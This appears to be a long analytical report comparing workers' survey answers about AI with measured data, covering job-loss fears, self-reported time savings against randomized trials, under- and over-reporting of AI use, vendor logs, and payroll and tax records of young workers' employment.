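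Gallup's answers can be roughly compared with Aoki and colleagues' survey of American and Japanese workers, whose median respondent expected generative AI to replace 20% of current jobs within five years. If 3.5% of workers in Gallup's survey think it very likely that they will lose their job within five years and mean an 80% chance, another 14.5% think it somewhat likely and mean 35%, and everyone else means zero, the average is about 8% (0.035 × 0.80 + 0.145 × 0.35). If "very likely" means certain and "somewhat likely" means 60%, the average is still only about 12%.

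This is consistent with workers being optimistic about themselves, but it is only weak evidence that they are. The two surveys covered different people in different years, and the other 82% of Gallup's workers may each see a small risk to their own job, which would add up across the workforce. The comparison also cannot show whether workers underestimate the risk to their own jobs or overestimate the risk to everyone else's.

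The Boston Fed found differences between industries that general optimism would not produce. Across all industries, 60% of workers expected layoffs or fewer workers in their industry and 10% were worried about losing their own job to AI, a ratio of six to one. If optimism alone caused this gap, the ratio should be similar in every industry. In trade, manufacturing and transportation, 65% expected layoffs or fewer workers, so about 11% should have been worried about their own job, but only 3% were. In education, 30% expected layoffs or fewer workers and 2% were worried about their own job. In consumer services, 23% were worried about their own job.

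Some of the industry groups are probably small, and 3% of 200 people would be only six. A single round of layoffs at one company would also be enough to make a "yes" to the industry question correct. Still, a gap this uneven suggests workers' answers depend partly on the work they do. A warehouse loader may expect AI to shrink the company's office staff and still think their own job is safe.

### Do workers know their own jobs better?

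If workers use what they know about their own jobs, their answers about those jobs should vary more with their circumstances than their answers about the economy. Groundwork Collaborative reported that pessimism about the economy was consistent across race, gender, education and income. But 46% of workers with a college degree expected AI to help with their work and improve their job, compared with 19% of those with a high school education. Similarly, views on the number of jobs in the country hardly differ by age among Pew's respondents under 65, but more than a third of Gallup's workers aged 18 to 44 worried about their own job becoming obsolete, compared with one in five of those aged 45 and over. People of different ages and incomes follow much the same news about AI, but they do different jobs.

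Workers also tend to be more fearful where AI can do more of their work. Makridis matched Gallup's respondents to a measure of how many of an occupation's tasks a generative AI model can do at least as well as a person. Workers in high-scoring occupations were more likely to fear losing their job. In Britain, 45% of workers with higher education were worried about AI replacing their job, compared with 34% of those without.

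Other results fit less well. In the Groundwork poll, 10% of workers earning under $50,000 expected AI to replace their job, compared with 5% of high earners, even though low earners use AI at work much less. Makridis also found that workers who strongly agreed that their organization cared about their wellbeing were six to seven percentage points less likely to fear losing their job. Their lower fear may be justified, since a considerate employer may be slower to dismiss people, or they may feel comforted for reasons that have little to do with the employer's plans.

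EIG and Makridis seem to disagree on whether using AI makes workers less worried. EIG found that workers who did not use AI were 18 points more likely than users to see it as a threat to their own career. Makridis found that frequent users were more than twice as likely as occasional ones to fear losing their job. Both findings could be right if occasional users worry least. The surveys also differed in what they measured: EIG counted personal use as well as use at work and asked about harm to career opportunities or job satisfaction, while Makridis asked about losing the job altogether.

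General pessimism affects both kinds of answer. Beliefs such as "America doesn't value hard work the way it used to" accounted for about 47% of the variation that EIG's model explained in workers' views about jobs in general, and about 45% in their views about their own careers. AI use and personal characteristics accounted for the rest. Because the two shares are so similar, pessimism probably does not cause much of the gap between the two sets of answers. But a worsening national mood could increase pessimistic answers to either question.

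### Do people picture different things?

People answering a question about the economy may also have a different idea of AI in mind. In *What Do People Really Think About AI*, Second Raven tried to explain two American results from 2025 by asking people in follow-up interviews what they were thinking of. Ipsos had found an almost even split on whether products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks (42% to 41%), while Pew had found that 50% were more concerned than excited about AI and only 10% were more excited than concerned.

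On October 30, 2025, Second Raven put the Ipsos question to 500 American adults, a sample matched to the census. An AI interviewer then asked what they had been picturing. Most had thought of generative AI tools such as ChatGPT, and others of virtual assistants, search engines, fitness trackers or medical tools. The more important difference was whether they had considered AI's effects on society. Among those who had considered only its effects on individuals, 62% saw more benefits than drawbacks and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% who had considered at least some effects on society, most often job losses, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed.

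Second Raven concluded that what respondents were thinking about entirely determined the outcome. The study cannot show that, because the interviewer asked for people's thoughts after they had answered, and someone who already disliked AI may have mentioned job losses to justify the answer. The second group had only about 180 people, though a 31-point difference is too large to be chance. The replication also did not reproduce the original result, since 50% agreed and 20% disagreed, about half the disagreement Ipsos had found.

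Even so, the finding is a plausible explanation for part of the gap over jobs. A question about people's own jobs directs their attention to their own experience, which for many means a chatbot that helps with emails, while a question about the whole economy directs it to layoffs and corporate profits. Researchers could test this with a split-ballot experiment, which gives random halves of a sample different wordings of the same question. One wording would ask people to think about their own use of AI, and the other about its effects on the country.

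### Why employers and employees differ

Employers are often far more optimistic about AI than workers in surveys. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports that 69% of employers were excited about new job opportunities from AI, compared with 35% of workers. The polling firm Opinium interviewed 2,000 members of the British public, including 1,215 workers, and 506 senior decision-makers at businesses with more than 10 employees. Employers and workers answered the same question, so they do differ in outlook.

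Some of the other contrasts come from differences in the questions asked. In the same summary, 56% of employers said AI was mainly assisting workers and 12% said it was mainly replacing them, compared with 24% and 32% of the public. Opinium asked employers about their own organization and the public about jobs in general. The full report, King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), gives 54% and 15% for employers, so an analyst should cite one version throughout.

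The report points out the same mismatch in a question about entry-level jobs. Forty-five percent of workers expected AI to replace at least a quarter of entry-level jobs within three years, but only 26% of employers expected this in their own organization. The gap almost disappeared when Opinium asked employers and the public about the whole economy. Fifty-nine percent of employers and 56% of the public thought AI was likely to eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years.

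Employers are also less worried about their own organizations than about the country. Sixty-three percent were worried about the economic impact of job losses caused by AI, but 45% were worried about AI replacing jobs in their own organization. Employers know their own hiring plans, so ignorance of those plans cannot explain this gap. They may be too optimistic about their own firms, or may be judging the rest of the economy from the news, as workers do.

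Two productivity figures that seem to conflict can also both be true. Eighty-six percent of employers said that AI had improved productivity, while 47% of workers who used AI said it had made no real difference to how well they did their job, leaving up to 53% who noticed a difference. An organization can become more productive when only some of its staff improve, or when people do the same work faster but no better.

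Employers and workers disagree most about whether new jobs will appear. Fifty-four percent of workers believed that AI would eliminate far more jobs than it creates, compared with 37% of employers. Thirty-eight percent of employers, but only 18% of workers, expected companies to use the savings from AI to hire people in new roles. Employers make these decisions, so their answer deserves more weight as evidence here, although they have a reason to present themselves as future recruiters. Even so, 51% of employers expected companies to spend the savings on more AI, leading to further job losses.

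## Compare answers with measured behavior

Employers who say AI has raised productivity and workers who say it saves them three hours a week are usually estimating without having timed the work. Researchers can check some of these answers against behavioral data. People report fairly accurately whether they use AI when they have no reason to hide it. They are worse at reporting what they use it for, and they can be badly wrong about how much time it saves.

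### Developers who misjudged their own speed

The best-known check comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 16 open-source developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

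The developers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had shortened them by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Economists had forecast a time saving of 39%, and machine learning experts had forecast 38%.

The measured times also came from the developers, who recorded how long they spent on each task. The researchers used screen recordings to check that the developers followed the rules on AI use. The developers' task records therefore contradicted their overall judgment. To make that judgment, they had to guess how long the work would have taken without AI, as workers must when a survey asks how much time AI saved them.

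The 19% figure comes from models that are long out of date, and Becker and colleagues warned at the time that later models might speed up the same developers. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for the 10 developers who had returned from the first trial and by 4% for the 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals included zero effect.

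The researchers considered even these results unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% said they held back tasks they did not want to do unaided. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Because the experiment missed people who refused to give up AI, the true savings were probably larger than the estimates. A survey of regular users has the opposite problem, since it misses people who gave up on AI.

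METR's newest test, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids asking anyone to work without AI. In this pilot, published on November 30, participants had eight hours to make the same piece of code run faster, and the researchers randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 users needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. This measures the gain from a better model, but not the total time that AI saves.

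An analyst should therefore not cite the 2025 slowdown as evidence of what AI does for programmers today. The trial is still useful evidence about self-reports, because the developers' estimate was 39 percentage points off and wrong about the direction of the effect. But it is only one study of 16 people. In May 2026, METR (2026) knew of no other study that had compared a survey with a field experiment on the same people, using the same measure.

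### How common the mistake is

*The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with a total of 2,691 participants. In one, some people predicted how long simple tasks would take with and without AI, and others were timed doing them. The predictions for working without AI were close (99 seconds, against an actual 94). But people expected the tasks to take 43 seconds with AI, and they took 86. On the easiest tasks, AI made people about 10 seconds slower, mostly because writing a prompt takes time.

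Workers can also underestimate how much they gain from AI, as developers did in an earlier trial of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, described in *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026). They were all writing the same basic program, a task that suited AI much better than maintaining a million lines of someone else's code.

| Study | Work | What people believed | What researchers measured |
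|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | Developers' own projects | 20% less time | 19% more time |
| GitHub Copilot trial | One standard coding task | 35% more productive | 56% faster |
| Yu and colleagues | Simple tasks lasting a few minutes | 55.7 seconds saved | 7.5 seconds saved |

The last row compares one group's predictions with another group's results, so it is weaker evidence about how workers look back on their week. Naming Olympic medalists in an online study is also very different from working in an accounts department. But the error is large, and people became more convinced that AI was faster after the researchers assigned them to use it.

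In a related experiment with 1,237 people, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026, *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*) found that AI did not shorten the tasks overall but lowered participants' ratings of their mental effort by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale. They suggest that people may overestimate the time AI saves because the work takes less effort. A worker who says AI saves an hour a day may be accurately reporting that the work feels easier, even if it takes just as long.

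Workers' estimates can still be useful for comparing tasks. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) reanalyzed METR's second experiment and estimated that AI cut task time by 6% overall, but by 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a large saving. If that holds up in better data, workers know roughly where AI helps them, even if they misjudge how much.

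A clock can mislead too, if a worker saves time by checking less. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) models a worker who trusts AI too much by a factor of m, for example by assuming that it makes a third as many errors as it does (m = 3). If κ is the average time needed to find an error that is there, the worker's net loss is:

Net loss = κ × (m − 1 − ln m)

If κ is 10 minutes and m is 3, the worker saves about 11 minutes of checking (10 × ln 3) but lets through errors that do as much harm as losing 20 minutes (10 × 2). The net loss is about nine minutes, although a timer would record a gain of 11. The worker's report and the timed task would both measure the time accurately but miss the net loss.

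### What workers report about time saved

Surveys by consultancies and software companies often report large time savings, especially among senior staff. Platformer's *The AI productivity paradox* describes a survey of 5,000 white-collar workers by the AI consulting firm Section. More than 40% of executives said AI saved them over eight hours a week, while two-thirds of rank-and-file employees said it saved them two hours or less. A sample like BCG's, in which two-thirds were managers or leaders, will therefore tend to produce a high average even if everyone answers honestly.

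Some of the difference may be real, since executives write and summarize more than most people. But Platformer also cites a PwC survey in which 56% of 4,454 chief executives said their companies had gotten nothing out of AI, and a study by the software company Workday that found reviewing AI-generated content used up much of the time employees reported saving. An executive who produces a report in ten minutes may leave someone else with two hours of checking. A survey of individuals would count the time the executive saved but could miss the extra work, unless it also included the person doing the checking.

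Epoch AI's July 2026 survey had more modest results. Respondents said AI saved time on 37% of the tasks it partly did and 53% of the tasks it mostly or fully did. They said about one in six tasks in each group took longer than before. On close to half of the tasks that AI partly did, workers reported neither saving nor losing time.

The survey has two advantages over a question about hours saved per week. It asked about specific tasks, which are easier to remember than a whole week, and it asked only whether AI saved or added time, not how much. Respondents also reported that AI had slowed them down, which suggests that they were not simply repeating the common view that it saves time. But METR's developers got the direction wrong, so some of the 37% and 53% may be mistaken.

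The figures do not show that handing more work to AI would save more time. Epoch AI notes that workers may delegate more when they are in a hurry, or when a task suits AI. A task may also take longer because the worker is doing a more thorough job. Workers used 66% of outputs with at most minor edits, which could mean either that the outputs were good or that workers did not check them carefully.

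Workers' answers also depend on what the survey asks them to measure. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked the same people in three different ways how much more value they produced, the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR expected this difference because people use AI to make things they would otherwise have skipped, such as a polished dashboard. Even the value figures may be high. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave lower estimates than any other group. METR could examine the public work of two people who claimed at least a tenfold gain, and it concluded that both had overstated it.

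Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample was weak. But the comparison between speed and value does not depend much on who took part, because the same people answered both questions.

### What people use AI for

Self-reports about use are more accurate. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) compares students' survey answers with logs from their ChatGPT accounts. Researchers randomly allowed some students to use AI and gave them the accounts. Permission raised AI use by 65.9 percentage points in the logs and 60.9 points in the survey. The survey also matched the logs on the most common use, explaining concepts, but students reported drafting and editing text with AI less often than the logs recorded.

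People who donated their chat histories for *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) made a similar mistake about personal questions. They tended to say they used AI to help them think through a decision, when more often they had asked it to decide. "Decision-maker" ranked third among the roles they reported but first in their messages. Neither study covered employees, but if workers misremember in the same way, a survey would undercount those who let AI write the memo or choose the candidate. Regulators might most want to know about these uses.

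### Reasons to hide AI use or exaggerate it

Besides making honest mistakes, people misreport sensitive behavior and attitudes to seem more acceptable, according to evidence reviewed in *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025). *Underreporting of AI use*, by Ling, Kale and Imas, asked 338 university students about their own AI use and that of their peers. Reported use was about 30 points higher for peers, a gap the researchers attribute largely to shame. KQED points out that students may instead, or also, overestimate how much their peers use AI. Asking about other people therefore does not reveal the true figure, but a wide gap suggests that the direct answers may be too low.

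Workers who fear looking lazy or breaking a rule also have reason to underreport their AI use. In a survey of 7,200 adults by the AI company Use.AI, 46% said they would not reveal AI's role in work presented under their own name, according to The Next Web's *Nearly half of adults would hide AI use in their work*. The survey is only weak evidence of how many workers hide their use now, because it asked what people would do and came from a company that sells access to AI.

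Other workers have a reason to exaggerate their AI use. In the Chicago Booth Review podcast *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, the host suggested that people may overreport their use when their employers want them to use AI, and Imas agreed that the context matters. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta told employees "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026. A worker there who rarely used AI would have a reason not to say so in a staff survey.

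Workers also have a reason to underreport the time AI saves them if they expect their employer to respond with more work or fewer staff. Executives who chose the software have a reason to overstate the savings. These motives could explain part of the gap in Section's survey, although no one has tested this.

An analyst can calculate how hiding and exaggerating combine. If u is the true share of workers who use AI, d the share of users who deny it and c the share of non-users who claim to use it, then:

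Reported share = u × (1 − d) + (1 − u) × c

Suppose 20% of workers who use AI deny it and 10% of those who don't use it say they do. If 20% of workers really use AI, the survey will show 24% (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.10), which is too high. If 80% use it, the survey will show 66%, which is too low. The same rates of false answers can therefore produce opposite errors at different stages of adoption. They also make growth look smaller, so a rise of 60 points would appear as a rise of 42.

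### What logs leave out

**Whether use was required.** According to Futurism, Amazon set usage targets for individual employees, aiming for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, and kept a leaderboard of how many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) each person used. *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) describes how some employees responded by running the company's AI on trivial tasks to raise their totals. Amazon had told staff that the totals would not affect performance reviews, but several worried that managers were watching. A software engineer at Microsoft told The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* about inflating usage to avoid being seen as using too little AI.

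At Meta, an employee's unofficial leaderboard recorded more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days for a workforce of about 85,000. That is around 700 million tokens per employee, far more than anyone could read. Token counts mostly measure how much work the software does, so they are a poor measure of how much people rely on it. They become even less reliable when people know their usage is being counted.

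Logs do not show whether a worker objects to AI. Two employees may leave identical logs, one because the tool is useful and the other because the manager insists, though the second may think the tool makes the work worse. Someone who refuses to use AI on principle also looks the same in the logs as someone who has never heard of the tool.

An employer's logs do not record use of a personal chatbot account on a phone, so the employees in Writer's survey who used unapproved tools would be missing from their company's records. Firms' own answers also point to use outside official projects. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18% of American firms used AI in a business function, but workers used it for their tasks in 23% of firms. So in at least 5% of firms, workers used AI although the firm had not adopted it for any business function. Any use that workers hid from the person who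 answered the survey would be additional.

Logs record activity, but not whether the work was worth doing. A study described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* found that developers with AI tools write much more code but don't release as much new software.

### Who publishes the logs

The companies that sell AI tools hold most of the detailed records. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) explains that researchers can collect such data where someone controls how the software is deployed, as its maker does. The sponsorship questions apply to logs too, because a vendor decides which conversations to count, how to classify them and which results to publish.

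Anthropic surveyed 81,000 users of its Claude models and used Claude's logs to estimate how exposed each occupation was to AI. *The AI workplace paradox* (2026), a news article about the results, reports that a fifth of respondents were concerned about displacement. People in the most exposed jobs voiced this worry three times as often as those in less exposed ones. Makridis similarly found in Gallup's data that workers are more fearful where AI can do more of their work.

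But all respondents used Claude, so the one-fifth figure is not an estimate for the whole workforce. The logs come from the same product, so an occupation whose workers prefer ChatGPT would look less exposed than it is. Anthropic also benefits from reports of productivity gains, and even workers' worries make Claude look capable. In the survey, more users mentioned being able to do new kinds of work (48%) than working faster (40%), which complicates a simple claim about time saved.

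Anthropic has also used conversations with Claude to estimate how much time Claude saves. A model reads the record of a task and estimates how long a person would have needed without AI. METR (2026) applied this method to 5,305 records of coding work by seven of its own staff, and estimated that they had worked between about 1.5 and 13 times as fast as they would have without AI. When a researcher asked several of them for their own estimates, all were lower than those from the logs.

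Log-based estimates of time saved may be more inflated than workers' own estimates. They count time saved on work that nobody would have done by hand, and an internal Anthropic survey cited by METR put this at 27% of the work done with Claude. Logs also omit the parts of the day without AI. Someone who works four times as fast with AI for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings is at most 2.5 times as productive over the day ((4 × 4 + 4) ÷ 8). Epoch AI, in an analysis of code written with OpenAI's Codex, likewise treats savings estimated this way as an upper limit.

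Outsiders can only partly check a vendor's internal data. Anthropic gave METR unusual access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions, but readers cannot check the redacted evidence behind them. Researchers can avoid depending on the vendor by asking users to donate their chat histories, as Sehgal and colleagues did with ChatGPT, though only some users will agree.

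### Which answers need a check

| What workers report | Likely error | Best check |
|---|---|---|
| Whether they use AI at work | Too low if use is shameful or banned, too high if managers reward it | Donated histories from every product they use |
| What they use it for | Too little drafting, editing and deciding | The same histories |
| How much time it saves | Often too high, occasionally too low | Timed tasks with and without AI, assigned at random |
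| Whether their employer requires it | Small, if they can answer in confidence | Company policies and usage targets |
| Stress, effort and control over their work | Depends on who may see the answer | No better source |

A government that wants to know how many hours AI saves should not act on workers' estimates alone, because workers may report a modest gain when there is none. If no experiment covers the occupation, the estimates can still help identify which tasks to time first.

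Answers about stress or loss of control need different treatment because behavioral measurements can miss both. Yu and colleagues measured almost no time saved with AI, and only the participants' own ratings showed that the work had become less tiring. Measurements could miss harm in the same way. A call center's logs might show that an agent handled the same number of calls after a new AI system arrived, even though the agent now follows its prompts all day and feels unable to use any judgment.

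Employers can measure some things that go with such feelings, such as sick days and resignations, but these arrive late and have many other causes. So the analyst should look at the conditions in which people answered. An employee who feels watched by an AI system, for example, is unlikely to say so to an interviewer from the company that installed it. In *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), a software organization had one of its own employees interview colleagues in eleven teams. The paper acknowledges that this may have shaped the answers, especially on sensitive topics, and that the data cannot show by how much.

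## Compare job fears with employment records

A worker who estimates the chance of losing a job to AI is making a forecast. To score it against later employment records, researchers need a probability and a deadline. Most polls on job fears don't ask for a probability, only whether people are worried or think job loss is likely.

### The one-in-five forecast

For *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, a National Bureau of Economic Research conference paper, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) asked American workers to estimate the probability that they would lose their job to generative AI within two years. The average answer was 20%. People who used generative AI at work averaged 25%, and other workers averaged 18%.

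The researchers surveyed 25,146 people in six waves between December 2024 and March 2026. They drew respondents at random from the panel of Dynata, a survey company, and weighted the answers to match the workforce. A random draw from this panel represents its members, who may differ from other workers.

The 20% rests on much less data than the total suggests. The first wave did not include the question, and the next four included it only for people who used generative AI at work. Only the March 2026 wave included it for all workers, and their forecast runs to March 2028, so nobody can check it yet. The survey also ended early for anyone who had never heard of generative AI, and those people would probably have given lower answers.

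The average hides a wide split in workers' answers. Among workers who did not use AI on the job, 53% put the risk below 5%. For that group to average 18%, the other 47% must have averaged about 33% to 38%, depending on how close the low answers were to zero. Some of the larger numbers may come from people who typed 50 because they had no idea.

Other surveys suggest a lower risk. Workers in Gallup's survey chose between phrases such as "somewhat likely," and their answers seemed to imply an average risk of roughly 8% over five years. Hartley and colleagues' respondents gave more than twice that for a period less than half as long. Different panels and answer formats probably explain much of the difference, so an analyst should treat the 20% as a rough estimate even before checking employment records.

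### How large one in five would be

Goldman Sachs estimates that generative AI could displace just over 9% of American jobs, or about 15 million, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs* (2026). That implies a total of roughly 160 million jobs, and one in five would be 32 million.

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the bank's economists also counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. It gives two monthly figures that we can scale to two years. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 job cuts in May 2026, the most in a single month, and Goldman estimated that AI was reducing employment by about 11,000 jobs a month as of June.

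| | Jobs over two years | Share of the workers' forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' average forecast | 32 million | |
| AI-attributed cuts, if every month matched the record | 926,000 | 1 in 35 |
| Goldman's model of AI's net effect | 264,000 | 1 in 120 |
| AI-attributed layoffs at their average pace since May 2023 | 119,000 | 1 in 270 |

These measures count different things. Goldman's model subtracts any jobs that AI creates, while workers were asked only about losing their own. The layoff count leaves out layoffs at companies that didn't mention AI. But if workers were already losing jobs to AI at the rate they forecast, the layoff count would be missing more than 99 of every 100 cases.

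Total job losses provide another check, because they don't depend on anyone naming a cause. Hartley and colleagues cite a federal survey in which 16% of workers lost a job within a year for any reason, which would be about 26 million people. Another 16 million losses a year would raise that total by more than 60%. An increase that large would appear in unemployment claims within weeks.

The forecast could still come true by 2028, but only if the pace changed abruptly, as it might in a recession. Goldman's Joseph Briggs found that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns, according to *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Even so, Goldman's estimate that AI could displace 9% of workers is less than half of what workers expect.

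### Knowing who is at risk and knowing how many

Workers can be wrong about how common job loss will be and still be right about who is most likely to suffer it. The Brier score, a standard way to grade probability forecasts, shows why the distinction matters. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so a lower score is better. If everyone in a group gives the forecast p and a share r of them lose their jobs, the expected score is:

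Brier score = r × (1 − r) + (p − r)²

The second part is the penalty for getting the level wrong. Hartley and colleagues found an average forecast of 21% in occupations more exposed to AI (those with more tasks that a language model can speed up) and 16% in less exposed ones. Suppose the two groups are equally large and that 1.2% and 0.8% of them actually lose their jobs to AI. The workers would have ranked the groups correctly but scored 0.041, while a forecast of 1% for everybody would get a better score of 0.010 without distinguishing the groups. The workers' ranking would still help an official decide which occupations to examine first, but their forecasts would be useless for setting a budget.

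#### Is the level right?

Workers seem to judge their overall risk of losing a job fairly well. In a New York Fed survey that Hartley and colleagues cite, Americans in 2024 put their chance of losing their job within a year, for any reason, at 13% on average, while the actual rate in the federal survey was 16%. The two surveys may define job loss differently, but these figures give no sign that workers generally exaggerate their risk.

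The 20% AI forecast looks odd beside those figures. A 13% risk each year adds up to about 24% over two years (1 − 0.87²), so AI alone would account for more than four-fifths of all the job loss that workers expect. People probably give a higher number when a question names one alarming cause. Hartley and colleagues set a two-year forecast beside one-year rates, which makes the comparison harder to see. They write in their conclusion that the 20% slightly exceeds the two-year rate of actual job loss, but a 16% annual rate would be about 29% over two years (1 − 0.84²).

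#### Is the ranking right?

Hartley and colleagues tested whether layoffs had risen more in AI-exposed occupations since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They used the Current Population Survey, the source of the official unemployment rate, up to late 2025, and job postings collected by the data company Lightcast up to February 2025. For every additional ten percentage points of AI adoption predicted by an occupation's exposure, postings fell by 2.7% and the share of workers becoming unemployed each month rose by 0.14 percentage points. Both results could be due to chance.

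The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a rise of up to 0.37 points, or about a third, in a monthly rate of about 1.1%. But job losses on the scale of the forecast are unlikely to have happened by the end of 2025, because losing one worker in five over two years would add about 0.9 points to the monthly rate.

One result also changes with the measure of exposure. With a measure that Anthropic built largely from how people use its AI, postings fell by 11% for every ten points of predicted adoption, a drop unlikely to be due to chance. Hartley and colleagues distrust this estimate because struggling companies may push their staff to use AI, in which case weak hiring causes the AI use rather than the reverse. Their objection is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the true effect is zero.

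An earlier Boston Fed paper, *Shaping the Future of Work* (Bracha and Tang, 2025), compared the share of workers worried about losing their job to AI with the share of firms expecting to use more AI in the next six months, across industries. The correlation was 0.37, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and there was an 18% chance of seeing one at least that strong if no real relationship existed. Workers' expectations of becoming more productive matched firms' plans much better, with a correlation of 0.77. Workers apparently had a good idea of where AI would be useful and a weaker one of where it would threaten jobs, although firms can plan to use more AI without planning to dismiss anyone.

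The results for individual occupations give little support to the ranking either. In Hartley and colleagues' survey, software developers who used AI at work put their risk at 26.4%, barely above the 25% average for all AI users, although theirs is often the first profession named as threatened. The survey had 228 developers, but most other occupations in its detailed tables had fewer than 40 people, too few to rank reliably.

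### What payroll and tax records show

The clearest sign of harm in American records is among people starting their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analyzed records from the payroll company ADP. They followed the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 million to 5 million full-time workers each month, and sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI.

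Employment records from the firms studied show no widespread job losses. Employment in these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed group of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups while it grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of these young workers in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (1 − 0.89 ÷ 1.10). The gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap.

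This gap opened because employers hired fewer young people. Young workers became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and the drop was no smaller in highly exposed occupations than in the least exposed ones. So the records show a problem with getting hired, while the survey question was about losing a job.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe these findings as early indicators and do not claim that AI caused the gap. Several of their own checks weaken the case that it did:

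- **Education.** Accounting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the estimated difference between the most and least exposed groups, from 18 points to 9. Something else may have hurt graduates' prospects, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But AI may also be best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, in which case this adjustment hides part of its effect.
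- **Earlier trends.** Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic and had begun to fall back before ChatGPT. Of a relative fall of about 30 points since mid-2020, roughly 13 points undid the boom.
- **Other data.** In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap between 2022 and 2024 was 2.2 points and could be due to chance. In the ADP sample it was 13.2 points over a comparable period. ADP's sample has more large firms and more exposed occupations than the economy as a whole.

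However, the gap kept widening for more than three years after the boom unwound, including after interest rates stopped rising. It is also concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with them. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar falls in the hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI in the United States and Britain.

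#### Denmark's linked surveys

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links Danish workers' survey answers to official monthly records of their earnings, hours and occupation. Statistics Denmark invited 115,000 workers to a survey in late 2023 and the same number in late 2024. About 25,000 responded each time, from 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including accounting, journalism, teaching and software development. The researchers could link the answers to the records because the statistics office knows who each respondent is.

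One study compared chatbot users with similar workers who didn't use chatbots, before and after ChatGPT's release. By December 2024 the average difference in earnings and hours was close to zero, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out an effect of more than 2%. The same was true even of people who used chatbots every day or reported large productivity gains.

Employment of young workers in occupations exposed to AI also fell in Denmark. But hiring and employment changed no differently at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots than at other workplaces. This is probably the best evidence against blaming AI for the fall.

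This comparison has weaknesses, though. About 41% of workers whose employers offered no encouragement, tools or training had used a chatbot at work, so many people in the comparison group were using AI too. Employers may also stop hiring beginners because they expect AI to do their work later, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues list as a problem with comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't. Records that end in December 2024 also can't show the effects of the much more capable AI agents that arrived afterwards.

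### What the records leave out

Hartley and colleagues found no clear rise in layoffs, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a 19% employment shortfall among young workers. Both can be true because layoff counts don't include people who were never hired. Workers aged 22 to 25 also make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so even a 19% shortfall across all their jobs would reduce total employment by less than 2%.

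Employment records seldom state why a job disappeared, so researchers compare occupations exposed to AI with others and attribute the difference to AI if nothing else seems to explain it. That attribution is always open to dispute, because exposed jobs differ from the rest in many other ways, including pay, education and how easily people can do them from home.

Work can also change a lot while earnings and hours stay the same. In workplaces that promoted AI, about 17% of the Danish chatbot users had taken on entirely new tasks because of it, such as checking AI output, compared with about 8% elsewhere. Humlum and Vestergaard learned this only by asking workers, since payroll files don't record it.

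| Record | Latest data | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP payroll (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | June 2026 | Employment by age and occupation | Causes, and trends in small or new firms |
| Danish registers (Humlum and Vestergaard) | December 2024 | Earnings, hours and job moves of survey respondents | Effects that reach users and non-users alike |
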